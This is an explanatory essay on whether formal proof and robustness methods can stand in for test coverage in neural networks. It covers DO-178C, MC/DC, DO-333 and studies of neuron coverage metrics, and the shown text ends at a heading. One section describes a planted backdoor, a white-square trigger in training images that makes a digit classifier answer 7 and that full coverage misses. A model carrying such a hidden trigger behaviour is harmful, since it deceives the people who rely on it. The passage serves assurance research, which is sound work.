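# How far formal verification and robustness methods can substitute for test coverage in neural networks

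## What does test coverage show about conventional software?

Test coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. Software engineers use it to judge whether they have tested enough, and in fields where a fault can kill people, such as aviation, the authorities that approve the software expect to see it. The measure suits programs that people write line by line to meet written requirements. A training procedure produces a neural network by adjusting many numbers until the network reproduces a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the rules by which it then works. Safety-critical fields already use such networks (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*), so their builders need another source of the confidence that coverage gives. The main candidates are formal verification, which proves mathematically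 that a network's outputs satisfy a condition for every input in a stated set, and methods for showing that a network is robust, meaning that its outputs stay stable when its inputs change slightly. Whether these can replace test coverage depends on what coverage achieves for conventional software and how far proof has already replaced it there.

### From requirements to tests

Software for civil aircraft normally follows DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation standards body RTCA issued in late 2011 to replace DO-178B, from 1992. The European equivalent is ED-12C. DO-178C sets objectives that the development process must meet but lets developers choose the process. Developers derive high-level requirements for the software from what the whole system must do, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They then write the source code, which a compiler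 translates into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

Take a simple alarm. The low-level requirement is that the alarm sounds if, and only if, altitude is low, the landing gear is up and there is no override from the crew. A programmer might implement it like this:

```
alarm := off
if altitude_low and gear_up and no_override then
    alarm := on
```

In requirements-based testing, a tester derives each test case, consisting of a set of inputs and the correct output, from a written requirement and checks that the software produces that output. The tester never takes the correct output from the code, because people who read the code first tend to assume that whatever it does is right.

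Passing every such test doesn't show how thorough the tests were, so engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that the tests have exercised. According to *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025), by the tool maker LDRA, they usually do this by inserting small recording calls into a copy of the source code and running the requirements-based tests on that copy.

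Statement coverage, the weakest common criterion, requires every statement to run at least once. For the alarm, a single test with all three conditions true achieves this. That test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" in place of the second "and". Branch coverage, which avionics engineers usually call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. Two tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and one that changes only the altitude to high. Both would pass on a program that checked the altitude and ignored the gear and the override. Requiring only that each condition take both values does not help much, since two tests can do that without the alarm ever sounding. The first could have the gear up, high altitude and the override on, and the second the gear down, low altitude and the override off.

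The alarm stays silent in both tests. The gear condition is the only one that holds in the first test and the only one that fails in the second.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes these gaps. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the alarm, four tests do it:

| Test | Altitude low | Gear up | No override | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
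| 1 | yes | yes | yes | alarm sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | silent |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | silent |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude but give different results, so altitude affects the result by itself. Comparing test 1 with test 3 shows the same for the gear, and comparing it with test 4 shows the same for the override. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, but these four tests are enough for MC/DC.

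In general, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, against 2ⁿ for every combination, so the saving grows quickly with n. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for NASA, report a count of the logical expressions in five avionics units from the mid-1990s. More than four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC takes at least 37 tests, while testing all of the almost 69 billion combinations would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

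How much coverage a program needs depends on the harm its failure could cause. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level, with A the most critical. Statement coverage applies at levels A to C, decision coverage at A and B, and MC/DC at level A only.

### The branch nobody asked for

Suppose the finished alarm program contains two more lines at the end:

```
if flight_number = 417 then
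    alarm := off
```

Perhaps a developer wanted quiet during a demonstration and forgot to take them out. All four tests still pass, because a tester working from the requirement has no reason to try flight 417. But the coverage record now shows a statement that never ran and a decision that never evaluated to true, and someone has to explain both.

The developer could have hidden the exception better by adding "flight_number is not 417" to the main decision as a fourth condition. The same four tests would then run every statement and take every branch. Only MC/DC coverage would be incomplete, since no test shows the fourth condition changing the outcome.

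*The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) separates two aims that tests and coverage together serve. Aim 1 is to show that "software satisfies requirements". Aim 2 is to show that "requirements cover behaviour", meaning that they account for everything the software does. The four passing tests are evidence for Aim 1. The stray branch is a failure of Aim 2, and tests drawn from the alarm requirement might never reveal it, however many are run.

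When tests pass but coverage is incomplete, Ashmore and Banks allow three explanations:

1. The software is right and the requirements are incomplete. Flight 417 might be a test aircraft on which the alarm really should stay silent, and nobody wrote that down.
2. The requirements are right and the software contains unneeded behaviour. The lines are a leftover, and the developer should delete them.
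3. Both are right and the set of tests is incomplete. The requirements do mention flight 417, and the tester missed the passage.

Coverage shows engineers where to look, but a person has to decide which explanation is true. According to the official clarification of the standard that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, any additional test should come from a requirement. If an engineer instead wrote the test for flight 417 from the code, it would have silence as its expected result. Coverage would then be full, but the test would pass despite the fault.

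### What full coverage leaves unproved

Ashmore and Banks say that complete requirements-based testing with full structural coverage does not guarantee error-free code. The alarm shows several ways errors can remain after such testing.

Tests can reach full coverage even when a condition contains the wrong number, because coverage records which conditions came out true and false, and a condition with the wrong number can still do both. Suppose the requirement defines low altitude as below 500 feet, but the programmer typed 400. Tests at 200 and 2,000 feet pass and give full MC/DC, yet the alarm fails to sound at 450 feet. A careful tester would add a case just below 500 feet, but full coverage doesn't require one.

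Omissions from both the requirements and the code are even harder to detect. Structural coverage compares the code with the requirements, so it can find something that is in one and missing from the other, but it cannot find something missing from both. For example, if the alarm should sound when the altimeter fails, but neither the requirements nor the code deal with a failed altimeter, the omission makes no test fail and leaves no line unexercised.

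The third weakness matters most for neural networks. The developer could remove the stray branch and store the exception as data instead. The program would then look up each flight number in a table of alarm volumes, where the entry for 417 is zero. It would run the same statements and take the same branches for every flight, so coverage would reach 100 per cent, but flight 417 would still get no alarm. According to Ashmore and Banks, the traditional method relies partly on a close link between behaviour and code structure, and strongly data-dependent behaviour should have its own specific requirement. Without one, Aim 2 fails despite full coverage.

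The approach still has a good record. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, wrote that no fatality had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. The credit belongs to the whole process of reviews, analyses and tests, of which coverage is one part, and the claim does not apply to software that correctly implements a bad requirement. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, which is one reason the industry looked for alternatives.

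### When a proof may replace coverage

Unlike a test, which examines one case, a proof can cover all of them. An engineer writes the requirement as a specification precise enough for a program to check, then runs a verifier, which tries to prove that the code meets the specification or to find a counterexample. For the code with the stray branch, a verifier would look for any input on which the code violates the alarm requirement, and could return flight 417 at low altitude with the gear up and no override.

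DO-178C has a supplement, DO-333, under which developers may use such proofs in place of some tests. Its authors had to decide what should then become of structural coverage. Running a proof does not execute the program, so there is no exercised code to count. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described in 2010 how the drafting group dealt with this: it went back to the purposes of structural coverage and looked for other ways to serve them. Moy and Ledinot give the resulting four activities in the published supplement the short names cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous. In substance, developers must show that:

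1. the proof covers each requirement fully, and every assumption behind it is known and justified;
2. the set of requirements is complete, so that it fixes an output for all input conditions, and input conditions for all outputs;
3. the code has no unintended data flow, meaning no dependency between inputs and outputs that the requirements do not call for;
4. there is no extraneous code, meaning code that engineers cannot trace to a requirement.

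Only the first condition concerns Aim 1. The other three serve the purpose that coverage served for Aim 2, and the alarm example shows why a proof alone would not be enough. If the only formalised requirement were that the alarm never sounds while the override is on, the program with the stray branch would satisfy it for every possible input. The proof would be correct but would not reveal the fault involving flight 417. That requirement alone would fail the second condition, because it does not specify what the alarm should do when the override is off. The third condition could also reveal the fault, because the design names altitude, gear and override as the inputs that determine the alarm, and a data-flow analysis would find that the flight number affects it too.

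Each condition has limits. A proof about the alarm may assume that the altimeter reports values within a certain range, and if a broken sensor reports a value outside that range, the proof no longer applies. Completeness covers only the inputs and outputs that somebody has listed. A tool can check that the cases leave no gap between them, but Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of detecting all missing requirements. The group's 2010 proposal required developers who could not demonstrate completeness to go back to structural coverage analysis.

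A proof about a program's outputs cannot reveal extraneous code that no input can reach, because such code affects no output. DO-333 leaves the detection of extraneous code to review or to analysis other than formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot attribute this to a result in computability theory, which implies that any practical tool will miss some instances. The supplement also requires formal methods to be sound, meaning that whatever a verifier reports as proved is true.

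Proof does not eliminate the need for testing either. Brown and colleagues expected tests to remain both mandatory and the main evidence about the executable code. A proof about source code also needs an argument that the compiler has preserved the proved property.

### Proof in practice

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, show what the evidence might look like. They apply three kinds of formal method (theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation) to one example, a dual-channel Flight Guidance System. In theorem proving, an engineer builds a mathematical proof with the help of software. Model checking explores all possible behaviours of a formal model and produces a counterexample if a property fails. Abstract interpretation calculates a cautious description of everything a program could do, without running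 it on particular inputs. The studies concentrate on evidence for the verification objectives of DO-178C, and NASA states that they do not represent a complete certification effort. They do not establish whether an authority would accept the evidence.

Model checking has also been useful on a real product. Cofer, Whalen and Miller describe its use on the ADGS-2100, a Rockwell Collins system that runs the cockpit displays of large airliners. Engineers expressed the software requirements as 593 properties, checked them while the design was still changing, and found and corrected 98 errors in the early models. This is good evidence for Aim 1 but weaker evidence about replacing coverage, because the benefit the developers report is better code and less work in later testing.

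For actual replacement the best example is Airbus. Moy and Ledinot report that a technique called unit proof took the place of some testing for critical software on the A400M military transport and on the A380 and A350 airliners. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function in logic, as conditions on its inputs and outputs. Another step produces the function itself in the language C, and a proof tool then tries to show that the code meets the conditions. All four of the supplement's conditions come into play:

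- the tool proves each property exhaustively, and engineers verify the assumptions;
- the tool checks that the conditions specify some behaviour for all possible inputs, and a person then reviews whether they give the right value for each output;
- engineers compare the data flow in the code with the data flow in the design;
- a separate manual review looks for unreachable code.

Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than the unit testing it replaced, mainly because a proof is easy to repeat after a change. But the high-level requirements were still written in ordinary language, and Airbus continued to test the integrated software against them. Proof replaced tests and coverage at the level where requirements were small, exact and close to the code. Adoption has been slow even at that level, and the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems names the lack of general consensus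 on how to apply DO-333 as a major obstacle.

These four conditions are demanding, and they come from software whose developers knew what every function was for. They are also the closest thing to an agreed account of what must accompany a proof before it can replace test coverage, so they are a fair standard for judging methods that aim to do the same for neural networks.

### What is different about a neural network

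A neural network is a large calculation built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

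output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Neurons are usually arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer produces the network's answer, such as a steering angle or a score for each kind of object that might be in a picture.

One neuron is enough for the alarm. Write a, g and n for low altitude, gear up and no override, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and set all three weights to 1 and the bias to −2:

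alarm = max(0, a + g + n − 2)

With all three conditions true the result is 1, and the alarm sounds. With any of them false it is 0.

A person chose the weights in this example, but in practice they come from training. The weights start at more or less random values. The training program runs the network on examples with known right answers, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The developers choose the examples, the arrangement of neurons and the measure of error, but not the weights, and they usually cannot say what any particular weight is for. Banks and Ashmore even argue, in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, that the training data captures the requirements the trained system should satisfy.

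Now give the alarm neuron a fourth input, f, which is 1 on flight 417 and 0 on every other flight. If its weight is 0, the flight number has no effect. If training happens to leave it at −1, perhaps because the alarm was always silent in the examples from that flight, the neuron calculates this instead:

alarm = max(0, a + g + n − f − 2)

The four tests from the table still pass on any other flight, and on flight 417 the alarm never sounds. The fault has the same effect as the stray branch, but the code contains no extra branch. In both versions, the program that runs the network multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function, and only a stored number differs. Two of the four tests run every statement and take both sides of ReLU's comparison with zero, so they achieve even full MC/DC of the program code, whatever the network has learned.

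A reviewer could spot the −1 among four weights, but networks in use can have millions of weights or more, and their important behaviour comes from many weights acting together. Ashmore and Banks conclude that none of the features that make test coverage work for traditional software, such as complete requirements and a close link between structure and behaviour, carries over to neural networks. Some researchers have responded by adapting structural coverage to count neurons instead of statements.

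## Why does neuron coverage not do the same job?

Neuron coverage is any measure of how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests has produced. Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed the first one in 2017, together with a testing tool called DeepXplore, as a counterpart to statement coverage. A neuron counts as covered once at least one test has pushed its output above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds the threshold in at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

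Two neurons are enough to show how little this can demand. Take the faulty alarm neuron, in which training left a weight of −1 on the flight 417 input f, and put beside it a neuron for a warning lamp that lights whenever altitude is low and the gear is up:

alarm = max(0, a + g + n − f − 2)

lamp = max(0, a + g − 1)

A test on any flight except 417, with low altitude, gear up and no override, sets a, g and n to 1 and f to 0. Both neurons then output 1, so with a threshold of zero, this single test achieves 100 per cent neuron coverage, even though the alarm still fails on flight 417.

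Neuron coverage also cannot distinguish this network from a correct one. The designers fixed the neurons and connections before training, so a network with a weight of −1 on f has the same structure as one with a weight of 0. Any set of tests that avoids flight 417 gives the two networks identical coverage.

Larger networks are not much harder to cover. Usman and colleagues compared 14 versions of neuron coverage and found that the standard test set of handwritten digits activated every neuron of one small network at a threshold of zero. On another network, a tenth of the test set achieved as much coverage as the whole set.

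### Finer measures

The obvious remedy is to ask more of each neuron. Lei Ma and colleagues did so in 2018 with a family of measures called DeepGauge. They first run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest output of every neuron. K-multisection neuron coverage divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test reaches, over all neurons) ÷ (k × all neurons)

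Suppose a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10. Tests that give it outputs of 2.3 and 2.7 cover one section between them, and a test that gives it 7.1 covers another. Neuron boundary coverage concerns values outside the training range. Each neuron has two targets, one above its maximum and one below its minimum:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their maximum + neurons pushed below their minimum) ÷ (2 × all neurons)

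A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper targets and divides by the number of neurons.

Youcheng Sun and colleagues, Ashmore among them, adapted MC/DC to networks in 2019. Neurons in one layer stand in for conditions and neurons in the next layer for decisions. Write i for a condition neuron, j for a decision neuron and h for any other neuron in i's layer. For every pair i and j, there must be two tests between which the following holds:

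change(i) and change(j), and no change(h) for any h

A change can be a flip in the neuron's sign or another defined shift in its value, and combining these gives four variants.

This criterion comes closer. If the alarm's four inputs count as a layer, it requires two tests that differ only in the flight number and give different results. The four tests drawn from the requirement contain no such pair, and a tester who looked for one would find the fault. But a correct network, with a weight of 0 on f, has the same coverage gap, and no test can close it. An engineer can tell the two cases apart when there are four inputs, but this is hardly practical for a network with half a million neurons, where most pairs correspond to nothing in any requirement.

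Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, starts from the training data. Each test receives a score for how far its pattern of neuron outputs lies from the patterns that the training data produced. One version estimates how likely the new pattern is, given the old ones, and another measures the distance between them. To turn the scores into a coverage measure, Kim and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound, cut the interval into buckets and count the buckets that the tests fill:

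surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test's score) ÷ (all buckets)

The choice of measure changes the answer enormously. Usman and colleagues ran standard test sets through networks that classify handwritten digits (LeNet-5), classify small photographs (ResNet20) and estimate an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway (TinyTaxiNet). Some of the results, in per cent:

| Measure | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
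|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| K-multisection, k = 10 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| MC/DC analogue, both neurons change sign | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| MC/DC analogue, both neurons change value | 15.2 | 99.6 | 46.9 |

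The tests cover either all of ResNet20 or 14 per cent of it, depending on the threshold, and no requirement can determine what that threshold should be. A low score is also not necessarily a bad sign. Boundary coverage is close to zero here because the test images resemble the training images, as they normally should.

### Four conditions that networks do not meet

The negative verdict of Ashmore and Banks on networks rests on four conditions that ordinary software can meet.

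For coverage to do its job, the set of requirements must be complete. Networks usually solve what Ashmore and Banks call "open" problems, for which no accurate, complete, unambiguous and verifiable set of requirements exists. A requirement to recognise pedestrians, for example, cannot list everything a pedestrian might look like. Developers must also be able to break the requirements down, level by level, until a programmer can work from them. This may be partly possible for a network, since developers can treat cases such as day and night separately, but the breakdown stops well short of a requirement for any particular neuron.

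Without those two conditions, engineers cannot interpret a gap in coverage. When passing tests leave a line of code unexecuted, the code may be unnecessary, the tests may be inadequate, or a requirement may be incomplete. For a neuron that no test activated, Usman and colleagues offer only the first two explanations, and they say developers can remove a neuron the network does not need. An incomplete requirement cannot explain the gap, because no requirement ever referred to the neuron. Engineers also have no document to consult when deciding between the other two.

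The next condition is a close link between behaviour and structure. In a program, running a line does what the line specifies. A neuron's activity is linked only indirectly to the network's behaviour, and researchers understand that link poorly. Almost every test exercises almost every neuron to some degree, as Usman and colleagues point out, so differences in behaviour come from the sizes of the neurons' outputs.

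Finally, coverage must be practical to measure. Ashmore and Banks observe that highly optimised hardware may not make individual neurons' outputs readily available. Even on research machines, measurement can be slow. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues computed 25 metrics for 100 networks, and the coverage metrics took the most time. This is the least fundamental of the four obstacles, since better tools could remove it.

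An indirect link might still be useful. If test sets with higher coverage reliably exposed more faults, engineers could use the measure without knowing why it worked.

### Does higher coverage expose more faults?

To find out, researchers needed faults to count. Most chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard algorithms for producing adversarial examples so that the altered images would also raise neuron coverage. They did this by adding a penalty for uneven activity among the neurons of a layer. They varied the weight of the penalty and other settings to generate 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks. They then correlated coverage with the share of images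 that the network got wrong. Of 64 correlations, two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The results were also erratic. For two networks of the same type, trained on the same digits and attacked with the same algorithm, the correlation at a threshold of 0.2 was 0.76 for one and −0.23 for the other.

Higher coverage was also associated with less realistic images in 44 of 64 comparisons and with a narrower range of network outputs in 21 of 64.

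Optimising for two goals at once usually worsens performance on each, which explains part of the result. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 per cent as the weight on the penalty rose from zero to its highest value. The experiment is therefore evidence mainly against using coverage as a target when generating tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues present it that way and do not call the measure useless.

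Dong and colleagues tested whether coverage correlates with robustness across networks. They trained 25 networks and retrained each with three kinds of adversarial example to get 75 more. They then measured the coverage that a standard test set achieved on each network and estimated the network's robustness in two ways. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one estimate, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the other. The only positive correlation was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage, on photographs. Retraining with examples that raised coverage more did not improve robustness more.

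Retraining may be part of the reason. When a program fails a test, the failure leads a developer to the fault, and fixing it improves the program. But Dong and colleagues note that a retrained network can be rather different from the original, with no guarantee that it is better.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a replication on four datasets and nine networks, gives more direct evidence on whether coverage carries any information. It used DeepHunter, a tool that uses coverage to guide how it transforms images, and retrained networks separately on the images that raised coverage and those that left it unchanged. The quality of the resulting networks did not differ significantly. Attacks that calculate which pixel changes would most increase the network's error also uncovered more failures than DeepHunter did.

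DeepHunter did find failures that retraining on failures from the calculated attacks did not repair, even when Yang and colleagues restricted it to similar changes of pixel values. A tester might therefore want both methods, although this supports producing tests in varied ways more than it supports using the coverage score.

### Full coverage with a backdoor inside

These experiments concern Aim 1, since they look for inputs that the network gets wrong. Usman and colleagues also ran a test relevant to Aim 2. They put a small white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, so that the network learned to answer 7 whenever the square appeared. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On ordinary digits the network was more than 98 per cent accurate.

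With 1,000 clean test images, neuron coverage at a threshold of zero and one of the four MC/DC variants had already reached 100 per cent. By those measures nothing remained to exercise or explain, yet no test had activated the backdoor. This is the same fault as in the flight 417 example, but in a network that was actually trained.

Usman and colleagues then replaced up to 100 of the clean images with images that contained the square. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 89.6 per cent. Only five of the 14 measures rose: both versions of k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and a measure of which neurons are most active in each layer. No version of plain neuron coverage or MC/DC rose, and some fell slightly.

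The five that rose did so when the experimenters added images containing a trigger they already knew, which doesn't show that these measures can find an unknown backdoor. A tester who doesn't know about the white square has no such images to add. Boundary coverage near zero would not prompt a search for them either, because clean test sets usually give that result.

### A coverage measure that can fall

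Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues tried in 2023 to design a measure free of arbitrary thresholds. Their neural coverage, or NLC, uses the spread of each neuron's outputs and the way that neurons vary together. For two neurons with outputs p and q, over all the tests:

covariance(p, q) = average of (p − average p) × (q − average q)

When p and q are the same neuron, this is its variance. For a layer of m neurons:

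layer score = (sum of the absolute covariances over all m² pairs, each neuron's pair with itself included) ÷ m²

NLC is the sum of the layer scores. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good measure, and only NLC meets them all.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the variance-based criterion is not a coverage measure. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had proposed a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but anyone can check their central example by hand. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 100. If two more tests give outputs of +5 and −5, the average is still 0, but the variance drops to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5. The larger test set scores lower even though it includes every test in the smaller one. Adding a test can never lower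 statement coverage, because lines that earlier tests executed still count as covered.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100, and the procedure discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

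The effect also occurs in real networks, but it is smaller. Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard image test sets 20 times each for three networks. The lowest NLC was 0.84 to 4.22 per cent below the highest on the simpler set, and up to 10.42 per cent below it on the more complex one. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total score, although NLC is meant to represent every layer.

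A ten per cent variation might not matter in a rough comparison of two test sets whose scores are far apart. NLC's lack of a maximum is a more serious problem here. A standard can require full MC/DC at level A because full MC/DC has a clear meaning, but NLC can grow without limit, so it gives no point at which to stop testing. Measures that count sections or buckets avoid both problems, but only because someone has chosen the boundaries.

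Kim and colleagues also criticize coverage studies, including much of the earlier evidence, for concentrating on adversarial examples and paying little attention to other faults, such as ordinary inputs that the network misclassifies or mistakes in the training setup. The evidence against neuron coverage is strong for adversarial examples but limited for other faults, and no comprehensive collection of real faults exists on which to compare the measures.

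### Language models

Most of this work used image-processing networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The largest transformer had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The classification experiments used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, plus 5,000 altered copies. Every alteration in one batch of copies changed the model's answer, while similar alterations in the other batch did not. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" led a model to treat two different questions as equivalent.

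Erroneous copies raised coverage only slightly more than harmless ones did. One erroneous batch raised the boundary coverage of a Llama 2 model from 45 to 67.5 per cent. In models of Llama's type, however, boundary coverage rose by an average of 22.1 percentage points with erroneous copies and 21.6 with harmless ones. Across the measures, erroneous inputs raised coverage only 0.32 per cent more than noisy ones, though a passage in the results puts the figure at 0.28. The difference was statistically significant for most measures other than NLC, so it is probably real, but it is far too small for a tester to judge whether a rise in coverage comes from errors or just from new inputs.

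Coverage worked better as a guide for generating tests. Ren and colleagues produced 10,000 texts by repeatedly mutating 1,000 originals, keeping the mutants that raised coverage for further mutation. The model got 1,589 texts wrong with random mutation, 1,604 with guidance by plain neuron coverage, 1,815 with boundary coverage, and 2,045 with three measures together. The gain is 3.35 per cent according to the paper's introduction, but 4.56 percentage points according to the counts in its results section.

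That is 29 per cent more failures than random mutation found, a larger gain than the paper's word "slightly" suggests. Plain neuron coverage, which did so badly in the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues, contributed very little when used alone. The comparison also leaves out the calculated attacks that outperformed DeepHunter on images.

### What coverage does track

The measures respond much more dependably to how varied a test set is. Usman and colleagues assembled six sets of 800 digits each, the narrowest containing only one kind of digit and the widest all ten. Eleven of the 14 measures were highest for the widest set. The other three were the same for every set, one at 100 per cent and two at zero. The network's accuracy was between about 96 and 97.5 per cent on every set, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that a set contained only one kind of digit.

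Ren and colleagues found similar results for language models. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class and 5,000 from two classes, and coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. In a second experiment, they compared a varied set of texts with sets of mostly near-copies. Coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 classification cases, and six of the seven exceptions involved NLC or plain neuron coverage at the lower thresholds.

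Kim and colleagues' criticism of an image experiment by Yuan and colleagues also applies to the second result, which used the same design. Near-copies can still produce varied activity inside a network. When Kim and colleagues built a large set from noisy copies of 100 photographs, it kept most of the diversity of the full test set, even when they picked the 100 at random. The evidence from classes is therefore stronger.

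Neuron coverage is sensitive to variety, which helps with Aim 1, since a test set without any fours provides little evidence of whether the network can read a four. It does not help with Aim 2, because coverage can show that the collected tests are varied, but a varied set can still omit an input like the white square, which was missing from a set that contained every digit.

Ashmore and Banks propose several other uses for the measures, and later evidence supports some better than others. One is to choose the network with the highest coverage from those that perform equally well. The results of Dong and colleagues don't support this, at least if the aim is robustness. Another is to generate additional training data, but Yang and colleagues found that images that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than images that did not.

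Comparing data sets looks more promising. Developers could check whether an independent test set produces the same range of activity as the training data, or whether further data would add anything new. For example, the test images for the runway network in the table came from a simulator and covered only 62 per cent of the sections, counting ten per neuron, against more than 85 per cent for the digit and photograph networks. Usman and colleagues take this as a sign that the test set may not have exercised the network sufficiently, although the network's average errors looked acceptable.

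The remaining proposal is to monitor a network in use by recording its normal patterns of activity and raising an alert when a new input produces a different pattern. The weakness that Ren and colleagues exposed matters less here, because a monitor can be useful if it detects unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the network gets them wrong. But it would raise false alarms over harmless misspellings, and somebody would still need to know what the network should do with the input that triggered the alert.

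## Where do a network's requirements come from?

Every proposed substitute for test coverage depends on a requirement that states what the network should do. A verifier needs a condition to prove. Robustness methods have a built-in condition, that the answer should not change near a given example, but this is of little use if the answer for that example is wrong. Rules extracted from a trained network describe what it does, and someone still has to compare them with what it should do. Deciding that a hidden behaviour is unwanted also requires some account of what the network is supposed to do.

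For open problems such as recognising pedestrians, no one can write a complete specification, because no formula over pixel values separates pictures with a pedestrian from those without. *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* (Chechik, 2019) notes that machine learning is extremely useful for concepts that are hard to specify, but that these concepts also make it very hard to assess the safety of the result. Banks and Ashmore add that machine learning is arguably the wrong choice for a safety-related application if developers can state the exact behaviour they expect, which would mean that the networks most in need of a specification are the least likely to have one.

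One way to narrow some of the gap is to spell out the concepts that belong to a term such as "pedestrian" and use them to look for omissions in the data, as Rahimi (2019) proposes in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*. This could reveal that a data set contains no wheelchair users, but it would not give a verifier a way to identify which pictures show one.

### Training data as requirements

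Banks and Ashmore's answer is to treat the training data as the low-level requirements and to review it as strictly. DO-178C lists seven qualities that reviewers should check in low-level requirements, such as accuracy, consistency and traceability. Banks and Ashmore turn these into nine questions about the data:

1. Does it reflect the intent of the high-level requirements?
2. Is it free of bias?
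3. Is there enough of it, and is it varied enough?
4. Is it correct in form and meaning?
5. Does it cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones?
6. Is it consistent with itself?
7. Does it conform to standards?
8. Is it compatible with the computer that will run the network?
9. Can anyone verify it?

The method's example is a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed on rough ground, where the usual switch on the undercarriage would not work. A network receives the drone's acceleration, height and airspeed and decides whether it is in the air, on approach, landing or landed. If the team could only collect data in good weather, it may have to restrict flights to good weather until it has more data. The data should also include landings in which the altimeter wrongly reads 100 feet, since one sensor may well fail, but it need not include landings in which three sensors fail at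 once.

A reviewer who checks the requirements for consistency can find a contradiction before anyone trains a network. For example, stray reflections from wet ground can make a drone's laser altimeter read too high, and a very smooth landing produces little acceleration. The readings may then look just like those of a drone in flight, even though the example is labeled "landing". No network can classify both the landing and the flight correctly from the same readings, so the team may have to add a sensor.

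This discipline is sensible, but it assures the data, not the network. A check for bias might catch a set of examples in which the landing-gear alarm was always silent on flight 417. But if the examples left out flight 417, they would not determine what the network does on that flight. Ashmore and Banks later listed disciplined requirements among the techniques that partly meet Aim 1, which seems right.

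### From a full table to an accuracy score

Developers who cannot write a complete specification can often write part of one. The options range from a full answer key to a single percentage:

| Specification | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full reference table | The right advice to a pilot for every listed combination of positions and speeds | Situations between the listed values |
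| A few safety properties | No advice to turn if a slower aircraft is far behind | Every situation the properties do not mention |
| Relations between inputs | A larger input never gives a smaller output (monotonicity) | Whether any particular answer is right |
| Local robustness | A slightly altered picture of a stop sign is still a stop sign | Every picture that is not close to a labelled example |
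| Accuracy target | 98 per cent of test pictures correct | Which pictures fail, and everything outside the test set |

Requirements that relate one input to another are attractive because nobody has to know the right answer for either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. No one knows in advance what the estimate should be, but a larger input should produce a larger estimate. Such a requirement can be too weak, however. If it only forbids the output from falling as the input grows, a network that always answers 7 satisfies it.

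### What a specification language can express

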